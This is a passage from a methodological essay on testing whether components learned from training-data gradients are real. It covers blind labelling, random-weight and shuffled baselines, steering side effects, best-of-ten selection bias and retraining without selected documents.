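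Changing the seed leaves the documents and the model the same, so gradients need two further tests. One learns dictionaries from different halves of the documents, and the other repeats the fine-tuning. Atoms from two fine-tuning runs can't be compared by cosine similarity, because each LoRA adapter starts from a different random matrix and its gradients have different coordinates. But both runs use the same documents, so the researcher can compare which ones activate each atom. Two unrelated atoms that are each active on 100 of 5,000 documents share about two by chance, so an overlap of 50 would be strong evidence that they are the same component.

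### Naming the component blind

Rosser named each atom by reading the 20 documents that activated it most. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, classify a label supported only by selected examples as weak evidence. A label becomes a testable claim when someone uses it to predict which new examples activate the component:

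1. One person or model writes a label from some of the component's documents.
2. A second, who has not seen those documents, receives the label and pairs of new ones. In each pair, one document activates the component and the other does not.
3. The second rater picks the document that fits the label, and the researcher compares the accuracy with 50%.

The inactive documents should match the active ones in length and answer format. Otherwise, a rater could succeed with the label "arithmetic" just by picking the shorter answer. This is a danger for gradients because Kim and colleagues found that they follow format closely. The number of pairs also matters. A rater who guesses has a 2% chance of getting at least 15 of 20 right, so about one of every 50 meaningless atoms would pass.

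A component can also fail a test because its label is bad. Paulo and Belrose (2026) point out in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations* that scores that depend on a label make it difficult to separate the label's quality from the feature's interpretability. One remedy is to show the rater four documents that activate the feature and one that doesn't, without a label, and ask for the odd one out. Random guessing succeeds 20% of the time.

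Even a component with an accurate description may reflect the text more than anything the model learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on language models whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. They used a Llama model with 70 billion weights to describe a sample of features from each SAE, then to judge from the descriptions where the features were active. For the largest language model they tested this way, with 6.9 billion weights, the scores for these judgements overlapped between the trained and randomised versions. When they kept the trained weights but replaced the word vectors with fresh noise at every token, the score fell nearly to chance. They suggest that the random networks may preserve the sparse structure of their input.

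The result holds less well for small models, where the gap between trained and random models was wider, as Bricken and colleagues had found with a one-layer model. Heap and colleagues also found a measure that separated the two, the variety of tokens a feature responds to. In later layers of the trained model, features responded to a wider variety of tokens, while in the random models they stayed tied to one or a few. According to a reply in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, several interpretability researchers think the result is valid but partly due to the automatic labelling.

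This worry applies to gradients at least as strongly. At the top of the network, the backward vector contains the correct answer whatever the weights, so an untrained model's gradients would probably still group the yes/no questions together. The control is to randomise the weights, recompute all the gradients and repeat the decomposition. An atom that also appears in the control describes the documents, and its existence is not evidence of what the trained model has yet to learn from them.

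### Random directions and shuffled gradients

Korznikov and colleagues tested SAEs on real activations by training three baselines on a middle layer of Google's Gemma 2 2B. Each had a part frozen at, or kept close to, its random starting values. The first kept the decoder's directions fixed, the second let them move but kept their cosine similarity to their starting values at 0.8 or higher, and the third kept the encoder fixed. The table compares the baselines with a fully trained SAE. Probing measures how well the single best feature identifies a concept, such as a profession. Editing measures whether swapping features can change one fact about a subject, such as the country Paris is in, without changing others.

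| SAE | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Nearly frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Automatic labels scored 0.88 for the nearly frozen decoder and 0.90 for the trained one. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that good scores don't guarantee that an SAE has learned meaningful features, though they don't reject SAEs themselves.

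The nearly frozen decoder is less random than it sounds because it still has plenty of room to learn. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can have a cosine of 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to that starting point. Across layers, models and types of SAE, the trained version beat the fully frozen baselines by a statistically significant margin in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, which measures reconstruction, but in only 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. Training evidently improves the SAE, but probing and editing are poor tests of that improvement.

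Random directions would be too easy a baseline to beat for gradients. Korznikov and colleagues used 73,728 directions in 2,304 dimensions, so an SAE could roughly reconstruct each activation by choosing among many random directions. A dictionary of 500 random directions in 6,800 dimensions can capture only about 7% of a gradient, even if it uses all of them. A fairer baseline uses the gradients of 500 randomly chosen documents as the atoms. If the learned atoms reconstruct new gradients no better than these, the dictionary captures nothing beyond the similarity between some documents. Random directions for steering should likewise come from the space that the components span, a restriction missing from ELROND's control.

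Shuffling the gradients gives a baseline for the whole procedure. In a table with a row for each document and a column for each gradient coordinate, the researcher shuffles each column separately. Each coordinate keeps the same set of values, but the shuffle removes any tendency of coordinates to vary together. The researcher then learns a new dictionary from the shuffled table and counts how many atoms pass the same cut-off for coherence, the average similarity among an atom's top documents. If this count is close to the count for the real gradients, the coherent atoms are not evidence of shared structure.

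An atom's coherence score of 0.1, for example, should also be compared with the average similarity of 20 documents drawn at random from the same dataset. The scores that Rosser reports compare raw gradients, not the rescaled ones from which the dictionary learns. A few steep directions can dominate raw gradients, so any two documents may look somewhat alike. Selecting the closest documents is a smaller problem, since among 5,000 random vectors in 6,800 dimensions, the 20 closest to a random direction have an average similarity to one another of only about 0.001.

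### Weight steering with side effects measured

The earlier checks examine patterns in the gradients, and steering is the first to test whether a component affects the model. Lamsiyah and colleagues list controls for interventions on activations, and most have a counterpart for weights. The researcher should compare the component with a random direction, scaled so that it changes the model's predictions on ordinary text by the same average amount. Matching only the length would be unfair, because a short step in one direction can change the predictions more than a long step in another.

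Steering tests of gradient components also need a simpler baseline. A component built from the gradients of documents with bulleted lists should make lists more likely, because those gradients describe how to lower the loss on such documents. The average gradient of all documents that a text search finds to contain bullets should do the same. If the component steers no better than this average, it may still be useful for discovery, but the steering result doesn't show that the dictionary isolated anything.

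A successful steering test means less if steering also has side effects. Rosser tested each atom on 100 questions, of which about 60 invited the behaviour and 40 were neutral, and used a text-matching rule to count the answers that showed it. For one atom, 94 answers contained bulleted lists, so at least 34 of those answers must have been to neutral questions. The atom had a strong effect, but it made the model use lists almost everywhere. A low count can also mislead. The count for the refusal atom fell to zero partly because the steered model replied "Okay." to incomplete requests instead of asking for the missing input. A fuller test would report the neutral questions separately, along with accuracy on unrelated tasks and the loss on ordinary text.

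Successful steering shows that a component is sufficient to change a model's behaviour, but not that training used the component. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe an experiment in which editing a model's activations changed its answer through a route that was unused before the edit, so the edit did not identify how the model normally produced the answer. A change to the weights could likewise activate a dormant route.

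### The best of ten settings

For each atom, Rosser tried five strengths in each direction and reported the best result. Taking the best of several noisy measurements overstates the effect. Suppose the true rate of a behaviour is 40% and none of the ten settings changes it. Each setting's count over 100 questions then varies with a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{100 \times 0.4 \times 0.6} \approx 4.9$$

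or 4.9 percentage points. Let $z$ be a result's distance above 40% in standard deviations. The chance that one idle setting stays below $z$ is approximately $\Phi(z)$, the normal distribution's cumulative probability, and the chance that ten independent ones all do is $\Phi(z)^{10}$. Differentiating gives the density of the highest result, and its average is

$$\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} z \cdot 10\,\varphi(z)\,\Phi(z)^{9}\,dz \approx 1.54$$

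where $\varphi$ is the normal density. The best setting is therefore on average $1.54 \times 4.9 \approx 7.5$ points above the true rate. The lowest of the ten falls about as far below it, so reporting the best increase and the best decrease produces a gap of 15 points from nothing. One time in twenty, the best idle setting would be about 12.6 points or more above 40%. Rosser's largest gain, for bulleted lists, is far outside this range, but the gain of 12 points for yes/no answers is not.

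The figure assumes independent answers. Real questions differ, and if 60 of them draw out the behaviour 60% of the time and 40 do so 10% of the time, the standard deviation falls to 4.2 points and the average rise to 6.5. With a fixed set of questions, the results can also be correlated across settings. If the correlation is $\rho$, the rise is multiplied by $\sqrt{1-\rho}$. A model that always gives its most likely answer would produce identical counts at ten settings that do nothing, so there would be no rise.

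To correct for this, the researcher can pick the sign and strength on one set of questions, then compare that setting with the unsteered model on a second set. If none of the settings has any effect, the expected rise on the second set is zero, whichever one was picked. The second set must be large enough to keep the noise in this comparison low. With 100 independent answers from each model, the difference has a standard deviation of 6.9 points, and with 400 it is 3.5. As a second safeguard, the researcher can run the same ten settings with several random directions and compare each direction's best result with the component's best.

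Choosing which atoms to report creates the same problem on a larger scale. If someone tests 500 idle atoms at one setting each, the best will score about 15 points above 40% on average. Work on activations shows how easily noise can determine such choices. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, trained four variants of an SAE from three seeds each. On nine of the benchmark scores, the best variant was different for each seed. Two families of scores fell as training went on, which would mean that training makes an SAE worse.

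### Retraining without the examples

Steering adds a component to a finished model. The most direct way to test whether training on certain documents produced a behaviour is to retrain the model without them. Data attribution uses this test in two main forms.

The linear datamodeling score asks whether attribution scores predict the results of training on random subsets. Heo and colleagues computed it for GPT-2 as follows:

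1. Take 100 random halves of the training data and a model trained on each. Heo and colleagues used published results, so they didn't have to train these models themselves.
2. For each half, add up the influence scores of its documents on a test text. The sum predicts the order of the 100 models' losses on that text.
3. Rank the halves by predicted loss and by actual loss, and compute the correlation between the two rankings.

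A perfect ranking scores 1 and an unrelated one scores about 0. If the actual order of three subsets is 1, 2, 3, a prediction of 1, 3, 2 would score 0.5. Because training runs vary randomly, even ideal influence scores would fall short of 1.

The other form removes the documents with the highest influence. Heo and colleagues ranked the training texts by their total influence on 50 test texts, removed the top ones, and fine-tuned GPT-2 again from its pretrained weights. They compared the result with removing random texts, because any removal can change the loss. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) trains a model from scratch without the most influential examples and checks whether a generated sentence becomes less likely. It uses this test to validate a score that takes less computation and measures how much a set of examples adds to the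 sentence's likelihood. Researchers use such substitutes because every subset needs its own training run, which makes exhaustive testing impractical, as *GRASP* (2026) notes.

*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) describes the evidence on gradient-based scores as conflicting. BM25, a formula that scores documents by the words they share with a query, beats gradient-based methods on some benchmarks and loses to them on others. On text classification, simple similarity measures have matched influence functions. Some of these benchmarks don't involve retraining. Heo and colleagues' retraining results cover only GPT-2, so it is uncertain how well gradients predict the results of retraining at the scale of current language models.

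*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* attributes part of the difficulty to redundant documents and to distracting tokens within a document. Redundancy is a particular problem for components because a component groups redundant documents, and its effect can be much larger than the sum of their separate effects. If two documents teach the same skill and either would be enough, removing one changes nothing, but removing both removes the skill.

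Training on random halves of the documents can't test whether a component is real, because both halves will usually contain many examples of it. Rosser's bulleted-list atom was active on 143 of the 5,000 documents, and a random half would nearly always contain between about 55 and 90 of them. A better test is to train a model without any of the documents that load strongly on a given atom. That model can then be compared with one trained without the same number of random documents, and another trained without the same number of documents picked by a text search. Each version needs several runs with different seeds.

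The rate of the behaviour before fine-tuning also matters. Suppose a model uses bulleted lists in 20% of its answers before fine-tuning and 40% afterwards. If it reaches 25% when trained without the atom's documents and 39% when trained without random ones, the atom's documents account for most of the increase. If it reaches 39% in both cases, either other documents have the same effect or the atom does not represent what caused the increase. Removing all the related atoms' documents together would help distinguish these explanations. This test is practical for fine-tuning on 5,000 short documents but would take far too much compute for pretraining.

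As of October 2026, no study seems to have run this test on a learned gradient dictionary. In the closest work, Kowal and colleagues removed the examples that pushed a model most strongly towards malice and found that the retrained model was less malicious. They had chosen the trait beforehand, so their result supports using gradients to find the documents behind a known direction, but it doesn't show that a direction discovered by a dictionary would pass the test.
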